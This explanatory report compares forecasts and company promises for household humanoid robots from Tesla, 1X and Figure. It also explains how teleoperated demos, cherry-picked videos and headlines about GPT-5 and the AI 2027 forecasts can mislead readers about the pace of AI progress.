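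The price may also depend on a few confident traders. At one point, one offered to bet 10,000 units of play money on "yes" if the price fell to 46%, and another offered 5,000 on "no" if it rose to 55%. Orders of that size can keep a price near 50% even when most other traders have changed their minds.

Forecasts also depend on how traders read the question's wording. When o1-preview was the newest reasoning model, one trader wrote that a suitable robot would "probably" exist by the following year. Asked for a number, the trader said 50%, and added that the robot might be a single laboratory machine that cost $1 million to run. Other traders took the requirement for satisfied users to mean that people outside the company must be able to buy, rent or at least use the robot, so a single laboratory machine would probably not qualify.

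These prices end in December 2025, so they don't include any reaction to Figure's test in 30 unseen homes.

### Narrower questions

Other questions cover a single task, a price or a number of sales, and several of them have at least two dated forecasts.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that changes diapers on sale | June 2040 (17 forecasters, October 2024) | July 2041 (18 forecasters, autumn 2025) | About a year later |
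| Robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house before 2029 | 56% (18 traders, November 2025) | 73% (22 traders, May 2026) | Earlier |
| General-purpose robot under $20,000 before 2030 | 42% (70 forecasters, October 2025) | 74% (112 forecasters, July 2026) | Earlier |
| Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 4.7 million (17 forecasters, November 2024) | 3.5 million (23 forecasters, October 2025) | Fewer sales |

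Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) collects forecasts of when people will be able to buy a robot that can change a baby's diaper reliably, safely and without help. Over about a year, the forecast date moved later by about a year, so the expected wait stayed at almost 16 years. The forecast was very uncertain, with its middle half running from 2033 to 2060 in October 2024. The late date fits the study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, whose experts ranked physical childcare as the hardest of the 17 tasks for AI to take over.

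Another Manifold question, *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test"*, is about a task that the Apple co-founder proposed. A robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and what it needs, and make a cup of coffee. The forecast chance of success by the deadline rose from 56% to 73% in six months, although it should fall as time passes without a success. If the yearly chance is constant up to the deadline, the date by which a success is 50% likely moved from the middle of 2028 to autumn 2027. The market has only 22 traders, so one or two bets could have caused much of the change.

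More people contributed to the rising forecast for the $20,000 robot. In October 2025, Metaculus gave it a 42% chance of being commercially available before 2030. By July 2026, the chance was 74% (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). The robot must be able to learn new tasks from video. The question page's reasons for a higher chance include falling prices in China, shared collections of motion data and a Physical Intelligence model from April 2026. The page also lists the need for teleoperation in complex tasks as a reason for a lower chance.

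Forty-two more people had joined by July, and new forecasters can shift the median even if no earlier forecaster changes their mind. Still, a rise of 32 points in nine months is too large to dismiss as noise. It shows growing confidence that companies will sell cheap robots that learn from video, though these robots need not do housework reliably. NEO, at exactly $20,000, would just miss the price limit.

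Sales forecasts, by contrast, fell. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had a median forecast of 3.5 million robots sold for domestic use before 2031. An earlier version with the same wording, which closed in November 2024, had a median of 4.7 million. Both groups of forecasters were small and may have included different people, so the drop of about a quarter is weak evidence that forecasters changed their minds.

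Even the lower figure would require very rapid growth. If companies sell 10,000 humanoids for housework in 2026, sales would have to quadruple every year, to about 2.6 million in 2030, for the 2026–2030 total to reach roughly 3.4 million. The starting figure of 10,000 is probably generous, since most humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research, shows and data-collection centers.

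Two more Metaculus forecasts have only one dated value each, so they can't show a trend. In October 2025, 161 forecasters expected Tesla's humanoid to be available to American consumers in May 2029. That autumn, 53 forecasters expected a "reliable and general household robot" in August 2032, with the middle half of the forecast between April 2029 and June 2038. Forecasters therefore seem to expect a well-known humanoid to go on sale about three years before a reliable household robot exists.

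The 2032 date also allows a rough comparison with Manifold. If the chance rises evenly from 25% in April 2029 to 50% in August 2032, it is about 30% at the start of 2030. Manifold's traders were giving about 50% at the time. Metaculus may have stricter criteria for the question or more cautious forecasters, but the gap is a reason not to treat either number as expert opinion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for general AI doesn't help here, because its definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations.

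### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) grades dated predictions that he first published in January 2018 and has promised to review every year until 2050. Most of the dates are given as "no earlier than" and a few as "by". He added another assessment in the summer of 2026, and the last column combines his comments from both assessments.

| Prediction | Date set in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 |
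|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | No earlier than 2026 | None yet |
| Expensive product that can do this | No earlier than 2030 | Date in danger |
| Affordable product that can do this | No earlier than 2035 | Date in danger |
| Robot that gives older people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Much further away |
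| Robots in service that carry packages from a vehicle to inside the front door | No earlier than 2028 | Much further away |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Very slow progress |

Brooks doesn't change his published dates, but his comments show that he now expects home robots later than he did. In January 2025 he thought newly funded startups might demonstrate home navigation in a laboratory within a few years. A year later he found that none had done so. Some wheeled machines, such as Amazon's Astro, could get around a house well but could not manage a single step. In the summer he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the 2030 and 2035 dates for products were "in real danger" because there had still been no demonstration.

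Brooks's record is better than it would be if he had made ordinary forecasts. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is wrong only if it happens sooner, and it counts as correct even if the thing never happens. Someone who expects slow progress could make many such predictions and rarely be wrong. Brooks seems to recognize this, because he admits that he was too optimistic overall, even where he marks himself right. Predicting that something will happen by a certain date is a stronger commitment, and the date for dexterous hands is 2040.

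Brooks also judges his own predictions and has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories. But he has practical experience that most forecasters lack. He started building humanoids in 1992, and a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He argues that the "homes" in humanoid videos are more like film sets, with wide, clear paths and no people.

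After that criticism, in September 2026, Figure tested its robot in 30 rented homes where the company had not trained it. This addresses part of the criticism, but it doesn't show whether the prediction about navigation is right, because none of the chores required the robot to climb a step.

Some of his criticisms already look dated. In January he listed battery life "measured in minutes" among the problems with humanoids, but Merritt reports that NEO runs for four hours per charge.

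In March 2025 Brooks made a new prediction, which runs until 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, partly because he thinks developers are training robots on the wrong data, with too little information about touch. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to be near, unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. He allows that dexterity may improve a great deal and still be pathetic, so the prediction needs a test of hand skills to be graded fairly.

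Some robot makers share his caution. Brooks quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, comparing today's humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that became one of Apple's best-known failures. Much earlier dates tend to come from the heads of other robot companies. According to Brooks, one of them expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030.

Brooks's dates are closer to those of the forecasting platforms than his tone suggests. He expects no expensive home robot before 2030, which is compatible with the Metaculus date of 2032 for a reliable one. The main conflict is over dexterity. If useful housework requires something like human dexterity, and Brooks is right about 2036, the forecasters on Manifold and Metaculus are several years too early. If a robot can do most chores well enough with clumsy hands, by moving slowly and correcting its mistakes, Brooks and the platforms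 could both be right. Robots already seem able to handle towels and pillows this way, but to meet Manifold's criteria they must also handle glassware safely and either cook or care for a live animal.

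## What companies, banks and the public expected of home robots

Companies' dates for home robots have mostly slipped since 2023, while banks have forecast very large numbers of robots in the long run. In April 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected to sell the Optimus humanoid to outside customers by the end of 2025. He now expects the first deliveries around the end of 2027. Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoids by 2060, most of them in homes. Musk and the bank could both be right, because the number of robots people own in 2060 depends on much more than when the first good one arrives. Public opinion is harder to trace because the best-known polls are from before 2023 and ask about robots in general or about care.

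### Promises and results

The table compares companies' promises with what had happened by early December 2026. The slip is the time from the end of the promised period to the event or, if the event hasn't happened, to the company's latest date for it.

| Promise made | Company | Promised event | Result | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Tesla | Optimus does useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | None doing useful work in January 2026 | More than a year |
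| April 2024 | Tesla | Sales to outside customers by the end of 2025 | Now expected around the end of 2027 | About 2 years |
| July 2024 | Tesla | Low production of useful robots for its own use in 2025 | Production-quality robots from October 2026 | About 10 months, if they prove useful |
| January 2025 | Tesla | Several thousand robots built, and doing useful things, by the end of 2025 | Between hundreds and about 1,000 built, none doing useful work | Missed; no new date |
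| January 2025 | Tesla | First outside deliveries in the second half of 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 | About 1 year |
| February 2025 | Figure | First tests in homes during 2025 | Published a test in 30 rented homes in September 2026 | About 9 months, if private tests don't count |
| March 2025 | 1X | Tests in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of 2025 | About 100 robots built by June 2025; no confirmed count of homes | Probably missed |
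| June 2025 | 1X | Consumer launch by the end of 2025 | Preorders opened in October 2025 | None for orders |
| October 2025 | 1X | First American deliveries in 2026 | No confirmed count of customers | Due by December 31 |
| April 2026 | Tesla | Pilot production during 2026 | Production started by October | None |
| December 2026 | Tesla | Customers can get Optimus in about a year | Not yet due | – |

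Musk made the first two promises on an earnings call that GuruFocus (2024) summarizes. Three months later, Morris (2024) reported that Musk had pushed back his schedule and now wanted useful robots working inside Tesla in 2025 and "hopefully, high production for other companies in 2026." In January 2025, Musk predicted that the first deliveries outside Tesla would come in the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech.

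He was more careful about the number of robots. Electrek (2025) quotes him as saying that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 in 2025, but that it would probably miss that number. He still expected several thousand and was confident that they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. Electrek later reported that he had admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. Estimates of how many Tesla built are also far below several thousand. Two people in the supply chain told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla had built close to 1,000 before production stopped. New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market research, puts the 2025 total in the hundreds in its *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)*.

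Some of the delay had causes outside engineering. Musk told investors in April 2025 that China's tighter export controls on rare-earth materials were delaying production, because Tesla needs those materials for the robot's motors. Milan Kovac, who ran the Optimus program, left two months later, according to Fortune (2025).

### How fast Tesla's date is moving

In April 2024 the wait for outside sales was 20 months. In October 2026, 30 months later, it was still about 14 months. The date had moved back by 24 months, or 0.8 months for every month that passed. If a date keeps slipping at a constant rate, you can estimate the real wait from the announced one:

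real wait = announced wait ÷ (1 − months of slip per month)

For Optimus this gives 14 ÷ 0.2, or 70 months, which would put the first outside deliveries in August 2032. If the date slipped by half a month per month from now on, the wait would be 28 months, until February 2029. The result depends heavily on the rate of slippage, and two dates give only a rough estimate of that rate. Tesla also now has a production line running, unlike in 2024, so the next delay may well be shorter.

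The current schedule has very little slack, though. On the October earnings call, Musk said Tesla still had to solve problems with the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability, including making sure it doesn't wear out after a month. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk expects to solve them around the end of 2027, when he also expects deliveries to start. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear. Tesla also lacks training data, because it has no large fleet of robots to record it. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots, at least ten times the highest estimate of its earlier production, and have them practice tasks in an "Optimus Academy".

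Reports of the same call also differ on how quickly production will grow. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives a target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, while Lambert reports that Musk allowed at least a year. According to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, Tesla has not published how many robots it has made at its factory in Fremont, California, or what they will cost.

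Tesla's plans for households are unclear. In October, Musk said that the first outside deliveries would go to companies, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, he said that "customers will probably be able to get Optimus in about a year" (Fakti, *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*). "Customers" could mean companies, but Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he was talking about consumer homes. If so, Tesla plans to supply families at about the same time as its first outside factories, which would leave almost no time to learn from the factories first.

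### 1X and Figure

1X has been inconsistent about when robots would be ready to sell. In March 2025 its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, hoped to test NEO Gamma, an earlier version of NEO, in hundreds or thousands of homes that year. He also said that humanoids able to do housework were still several years from going on sale, according to heise online's *1X wants to test humanoid robots in private households before 2025*. Seven months later 1X was taking orders for such a robot, NEO. Its limited abilities at launch suggest that 1X had lowered its standard for selling a robot, not that the technology was ready years early.

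By June 2025, 1X had built roughly 100 NEOs across several hardware versions and was testing them in employees' homes, according to TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025). To reach even the low end of Børnich's range, it would have had to build several times as many in six months and find homes for them. In an April 2026 press release, 1X said it planned to start customer shipments later that year and to raise its capacity to more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. In October its order page still gave 2026 for the first American deliveries, according to Market Business News. 1X has said only that deliveries will start, so a single delivery before the end of December would meet that target.

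In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced "alpha" tests in homes, meaning very early trials, for that year. New Atlas' *Figure's humanoid robots will take on your household chores this year* (2025) says this was two years ahead of schedule. EMARKETER's *Figure AI to start testing humanoid robots in homes* quotes Adcock as saying that the Helix robot policy was "advancing faster than any of us anticipated." Figure may have run private tests in 2025, but its first published test in unseen homes came in September 2026, about nine months after the accelerated date and about as far ahead of the original date of 2027.

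The promises that companies kept were ones they could meet while their robots were still bad at housework. Tesla started a production line, and 1X opened a web page for orders. The clearest failures were promises that robots would do useful work. Musk's earlier record fits this pattern. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker* (2026) counted 11 promises he made about Optimus between 2021 and 2025 and found that only one, to show a working prototype in 2022, had been fulfilled by April 2026. Some of the other ten were partly met or could not be verified, so he did not necessarily miss ten deadlines.

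### Why companies announce early dates

Tesla has a strong reason to want investors to believe in Optimus. Its car sales fell 13% worldwide in the first half of 2025, and its European Union deliveries fell 40% that July. Musk has said Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, although the company reports no revenue from it today. If shareholders already value Tesla partly as a robot maker, a delay to Optimus could lower the share price long before it affected sales.

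Startups face similar pressure from private investors. Figure raised $675 million in 2024 from backers including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Jeff Bezos, and investors valued it at $39 billion in 2025, according to CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*. That valuation makes sense only if investors expect very large sales. Sales in 2028 are also worth more to them than the same sales in 2038.

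An ambitious date can be wrong as a forecast but still help home robots arrive sooner. Companies need engineers and money long before a home robot earns anything, and few people would leave a good job to work on a product that its own founder expects in 2045. According to CzechCrunch, Adcock started Figure with about $20 million and then hired people from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple. Within a few years, Figure ran one of the most careful home tests that any robot maker has published.

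In 2019 Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis operating by 2020, according to Verdict. Tesla began a trial in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. By December 2026, six years after the target date, it said it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis, in Texas, about a thousandth of the promised number. Anyone who planned around the 2020 date was wrong, as were people who concluded from the missed dates that Tesla would never run a robotaxi service.

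The defence justifies setting ambitious goals inside a company, but not presenting them to customers and shareholders as likely. Musk distinguished his goal from his forecast in January 2025, when he said that Tesla's plan was 10,000 robots but that it would probably fall short. Even his more cautious figure was much too high. It is also hard to show that the dates attracted investment. Bank of America estimates that annual funding for humanoid robotics rose from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025, but progress in AI could have attracted investors even if no founder had promised anything.

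Tight deadlines may also make safety problems harder to raise. Figure's former head of product safety has sued the company, claiming it fired him after he warned that its robot was strong enough to break a human skull. Figure denies the accusation.

### What the banks are counting

Banks forecast the size of the robot market rather than when robots would work. In 2022 Goldman Sachs estimated that the market for humanoid robots would be worth about $6 billion in 10 to 15 years. In early 2024 it raised its estimate for 2035 to $38 billion, based on sales of about 1.4 million robots that year at roughly $27,000 each. It attributed the increase partly to falling manufacturing costs. Cheaper motors and batteries can lead companies to buy more robots even if the robots get no better at household tasks.

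Morgan Stanley and Bank of America later published mid-century forecasts. In 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast about a billion humanoids by 2050, but only about 80 million of them in homes. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the research note that contains the Bank of America figures.

| Bank | Year of the total | Humanoids in use | Share in homes | Number in homes |
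|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2050 | About 1 billion | About 8% | About 80 million |
| Bank of America | 2060 | 3 billion | 62% | About 1.9 billion |

The two banks' forecasts for workplaces are much closer. Morgan Stanley forecasts roughly 920 million humanoids outside homes in 2050, and Bank of America forecasts about 1.1 billion in 2060. For both to be right about homes, the number of household humanoids would have to grow about 23-fold in ten years, or 37% a year. That's possible for a new product, but the banks more likely disagree about whether families will want one. If the world has 10 billion people in 2060, living in households of three, Bank of America's forecast would put a humanoid in more than half of all homes.

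Bank of America's analysts expect aging populations, staff shortages and rising wages to make humanoids attractive to employers even before the robots can match a person. They also expect the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030. Western companies were paying $90,000 to $100,000 to produce each of their early robots.

This reasoning works better for a warehouse than for a home, because a warehouse can keep the robot busy. The cost of an hour's work is roughly:

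cost per hour = (price ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ hours of human work replaced per year

Suppose a robot sells for the cost of its parts, lasts five years and needs $3,000 of upkeep a year. In a warehouse it works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, so it replaces 2,000 hours of human work. In a home it replaces ten hours of housework a week, or 520 a year. At a price of $35,000, each hour of human work replaced costs $5 in the warehouse and about $19 in the home. At $17,000, it costs about $3 in the warehouse and $12 in the home. Warehouse operators compare these costs with wages, but most families compare them with their own unpaid time, and they can postpone chores such as ironing at no cost.

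Families that already pay for care are an exception. They have the strongest financial reason to buy a robot, since it might replace a worker they can't find or afford. But experts have rated caring for people as harder to automate than cleaning or laundry, so these families may have to wait longest for a robot that can do the job.

### A bigger total is not an earlier date

The number of robots in homes in 2060 depends on when a reliable one arrives, how fast families adopt it and how many ever want one. If one bank expects a reliable home robot in 2040 and thinks 10% of the world's 3 billion households will own one by 2060, its forecast is 300 million robots. If another bank expects the robot in 2045 but thinks 60% of households will own one by 2060, its forecast is 1.8 billion. The second forecast is six times as large, even though it assumes a later arrival.

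Bank of America's total depends little on an early start. It forecasts more home robots than the other bank does, but Lichtenberg describes the household humanoid in its forecast as "a 2040s story". An investor who reads the headline about 3 billion robots might expect one at home sooner than that. The research firm Counterpoint, whose figures the bank uses, expects 72% of humanoid installations to be in warehouses, car plants and other factories by 2027, and another 12% in shops and services, which leaves at most 16% for homes and everything else.

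In the near term, Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, or growth of about 91% a year, though Lichtenberg gives 86%. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, so manufacturers would have to ship about 65,000 in the second half, about 2.6 times as many, to reach 90,000. The bank's 2026 forecast looks too high unless it counts machines that IDC leaves out.

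Hardly anything that happens in the next ten years, including a shortfall in 2026, could refute the bank's forecast of 3 billion humanoids in use in 2060. If each robot lasts ten years, keeping that many in use means making 300 million a year, 250 times the bank's forecast for 2030. No company has made humanoids on a scale close to that, so the 2060 forecast relies on an assumption about adoption rather than past sales.

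Banks also benefit from big forecasts for a new industry, because these encourage companies to raise money and clients to trade shares, and banks earn fees on both. Their analysts don't depend on a single robot maker as Adcock does, so they have less reason to name an early year for a particular product. But they have little to lose by forecasting a large number for 2060, because clients are unlikely to remember by then who made the forecast.

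### What the public wants

Pollsters can ask people whether they expect household robots, want one or would pay for one, and the answers may be very different. Someone may expect most homes to have a robot by 2040 and still not want one near their children.

In the 2012 Eurobarometer, a survey that the European Commission runs in every EU country, 70% of more than 26,000 people said they had a positive view of robots. When the Commission repeated the question in 2014, 64% did. The figure in 2017 was 61%, but it isn't directly comparable because the question by then covered robots and artificial intelligence together. The question was also very general, so people could answer it with factory robots in mind, without considering whether they wanted a robot at home.

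The Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 American adults in May 2017. It described a robot caregiver for older people and asked whether respondents would be interested in one for themselves or a family member. About 41% said they would. This question was closer to household use, but it was about care, which people may find more worrying than laundry, and it mentioned no real product or price. Both polls are too old to show whether attitudes have changed since 2023.

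Preorders are newer and involve at least a refundable deposit. But even if the first 10,000 reservations for NEO all came from the United States, they would represent fewer than one American household in 10,000. We can learn almost nothing from them about the families Bank of America expects to buy robots in the 2040s.

People may also change their minds once they have seen the machines at work. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Corso (2026) compares home robots with early passenger elevators, which frightened people so much that human operators stayed on board even after the controls became simple. The operators helped the public learn to trust the elevators. Corso, a robotics professor who co-founded an AI company, doesn't think human operators are the solution for home robots, because privacy matters more in the home, but 1X is trying a similar approach with its remote experts.

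Corso also argues that a home robot must work safely 99.999% of the time, since one mistake could mean a stove left on or a missed pill. At five chores a day, that would allow one failure in about 55 years. Buyers might insist on that for cooking or for looking after a parent, but few would for folding towels. Pollsters who asked only whether people would like a household robot would combine these cases. They would learn more by describing a particular robot, including its price, failure rate and any remote operator, and repeating the same question every year.

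## Why demonstrations and headlines mislead about pace

A robot video, a product launch or a news story about a forecast can be accurate and still be poor evidence of how fast AI is progressing. Detecting acceleration requires several comparable measurements over time, and a video or launch provides one at most. Between 2024 and 2026, such evidence sometimes made progress look faster than it was, and sometimes slower.

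### Hidden help at Tesla's robot event

On October 10, 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots walked through the crowd, served drinks and chatted with guests at "We, Robot", an event near Los Angeles. Many guests described these interactions as a highlight of the evening. According to unnamed insiders in The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), Tesla employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions and controlled some of what the robots did. The insiders also said that the robots used AI to walk without outside control.

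Some guests learned that people were helping the robots. When a guest asked, one robot replied that it was "assisted by a human" and "not yet fully autonomous". Another guest, Robert Scoble, posted online that a person was assisting the robot that served his drink, and that an engineer had told him AI controlled the walking (Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'* reproduces his posts). But Tesla did not advertise the help, as Fortune (2025) points out, and livestream viewers couldn't ask the robots questions. One viewer realized only after watching guests' videos that people were controlling the robots.

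Two financial analysts disagreed about the event. Dan Ives of Wedbush called it "jaw-dropping", according to Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley believed the robots had relied on people and saw no "significant progress", Xataka On reports. Jonas's view fits the robots' drink service and conversation better than their walking, which they apparently did on their own.

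Hidden human help can also make later progress look slower than it is. If Optimus learns to serve drinks by itself in 2027, it might look no better on film than it did in 2024, when it needed an operator. In October 2025 Musk wrote that an Optimus practicing martial arts in a video was "AI, not tele-operated". That is the right thing to disclose, but viewers can't check it from the video.

### A video without a count of attempts

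Even if nobody is controlling the robot, a video of one success doesn't show how often the robot fails. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of a perfect clip = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A robot that succeeds only 20% of the time will produce a perfect clip within ten attempts 89% of the time.

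| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a perfect clip in 10 attempts | Chance of a perfect clip in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

So the clip is weak evidence that the robot is good. Suppose you think a robot is equally likely to have a 20% or a 90% success rate. If the company could film ten attempts and publish the best, a perfect clip should raise your probability that the rate is 90% only from 50% to about 53%. If the company instead announces a single attempt in advance and shows it live, a success should raise it to about 82%.

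Videos are an even worse guide to the pace of progress. If a company's robot succeeds 2% of the time, making 50 attempts instead of ten raises the chance of filming at least one success from 18% to 64%. An increase in robot videos may therefore mean that companies have more robots and more time to film them. When a robot's success rate later rises from 20% to 90%, the clips may look the same, even though the improvement matters a lot to a buyer.

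Figure's dishwasher video had this problem because the company didn't give the number of attempts. A better video would show a series of attempts without cuts. Ten successes in a row would indicate with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 74% of the time, and thirty in a row would raise that minimum to about 90%. These figures hold only if the company chooses which attempts to publish before it knows how they went.

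### NEO's first press trial

1X disclosed that a person helped NEO in its first press trial, but people still drew the wrong conclusion from the trial. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched the robot do chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously.

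NEO attempted no tasks on its own in Stern's trial, so the trial doesn't show how often the robot would succeed without help. It also doesn't support DroneXL's (2025) claim that "every task requires a remote human operator". 1X's FAQ, quoted by TBPN Digest (2025), describes NEO as autonomous "by default", with experts available for unfamiliar chores. The company could be exaggerating, but the trial can't settle that either.

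The trial is more useful as evidence about the robot's body. If a person who knows how to fold a shirt needs two minutes to do it with NEO's arms, a policy that learns by copying that person will probably take about as long at first.

Dave Touretzky, who works on AI education, described the human operators as an interim strategy until 1X has enough training data (Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*). If he is right, operators should be doing less of the work over time. 1X could show this by publishing every month the minutes of human control per hour of completed housework, along with the mix of chores. A fall from 30 minutes to 20 to 10 would be much better evidence of progress than another press trial.

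### GPT-5 and the reports of a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many journalists took it as a sign that AI progress was slowing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects some of the headlines, including New Scientist's "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down" and the Financial Times's "Is AI hitting a wall?" Four days after the release, The Conversation (2025) published an article asking whether AI had just plateaued. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* claimed that gains on benchmarks appeared to be slowing.

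The ECI shows no slowdown around GPT-5. The scores below come from Epoch AI's mid-2026 table and differ slightly from those in other editions of the index.

| Model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 |
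| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 |

Nobody could have identified a slowdown from the release of GPT-5 alone. From o3 to GPT-5, the best score rose by 2.9 points in less than four months, or about 9 points a year. The trend of roughly 15 points a year would have produced a gain of 4.6 points, but the shortfall of under 2 points is small compared with Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, which runs from 147.3 to 156.3. Over the next eight and a half months, the best score rose at about 16 points a year.

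Disappointment with GPT-5 itself was reasonable. On a set of PhD-level science questions it did about as well as models from Google and xAI, and its gain in advanced mathematics only matched the trend (Wildeford, in *GPT-5*). *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes misleading graphs and usage limits at the launch, and reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%. These results suggest that OpenAI's rivals had caught up with it, but they don't show that the whole field had slowed down.

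GPT-5's name also encouraged a misleading comparison with GPT-4. Zvi argued in *GPT-5* that the model was a large advance on GPT-4, but that OpenAI had already released most of that advance as o1 and o3. On the ECI, o3 had covered about 21 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If OpenAI had skipped those releases, GPT-5 would have looked like a huge leap, even with the same abilities and release date.

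Comparing numbered versions can also mislead, because the time between releases varies. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The first gain took almost 34 months, or one doubling every 6.5 months, and the second took about 29, or one every 6.2 months. On this measure, progress was slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5, despite the smaller total gain.

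It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from a single release that AI progress has sped up again, as many people did after Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

### How newspapers misread the *AI 2027* forecasts

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had moved their predicted dates later, but made the change look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the articles compared an old most likely year with new results based on medians.

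One newspaper, The Independent, wrote that the group had thought 2027 the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) following later that year. It then said the group now predicted superintelligence in 2034. A reader who subtracts one date from the other gets a delay of seven years, though the article also mentions a delay of about three years.

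The group's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it also calls top-expert-dominating AI, moved much less. Kokotajlo's median moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved back about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035.

The scenario was set in 2027, but Lifland's median for AGI was already 2031 when it came out in April 2025. The newspapers' comparison is mistaken because it would have shown a four-year delay that same day, although Lifland hadn't changed his mind. Astral Codex Ten, whose author worked on the scenario, suggested at the time that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

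Several newspaper articles also presented the new model's results as Kokotajlo's view, although the results displayed on the AI Futures Project's website used Lifland's settings. The group accepts some responsibility because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. The website now shows Kokotajlo's settings first.

The forecasters' earlier dates put the change in perspective.

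| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's forecast was several years later than it had been in April 2025 but 25 years earlier than in 2021. A headline about either change would have been accurate, but the two would have given readers opposite impressions of where he thought AI was heading. By April 2026, both forecasters had moved their median forecasts for AGI earlier again, by about a year and a half, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

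### When programmers felt faster but were slower

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test how well people who use AI every day can judge how much it speeds them up. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two. One participant, Domenic, described one of the projects as an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

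The programmers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on that task. Without random assignment, programmers would choose AI for the tasks that suit it, and the two groups of tasks wouldn't be comparable.

Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

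Many people summarized the result as "AI slows down developers", but METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion. The slowdown finding is about particular tools on particular projects in early 2025, and it could become outdated within months. A participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. He had also left important or daunting tasks out of the study because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

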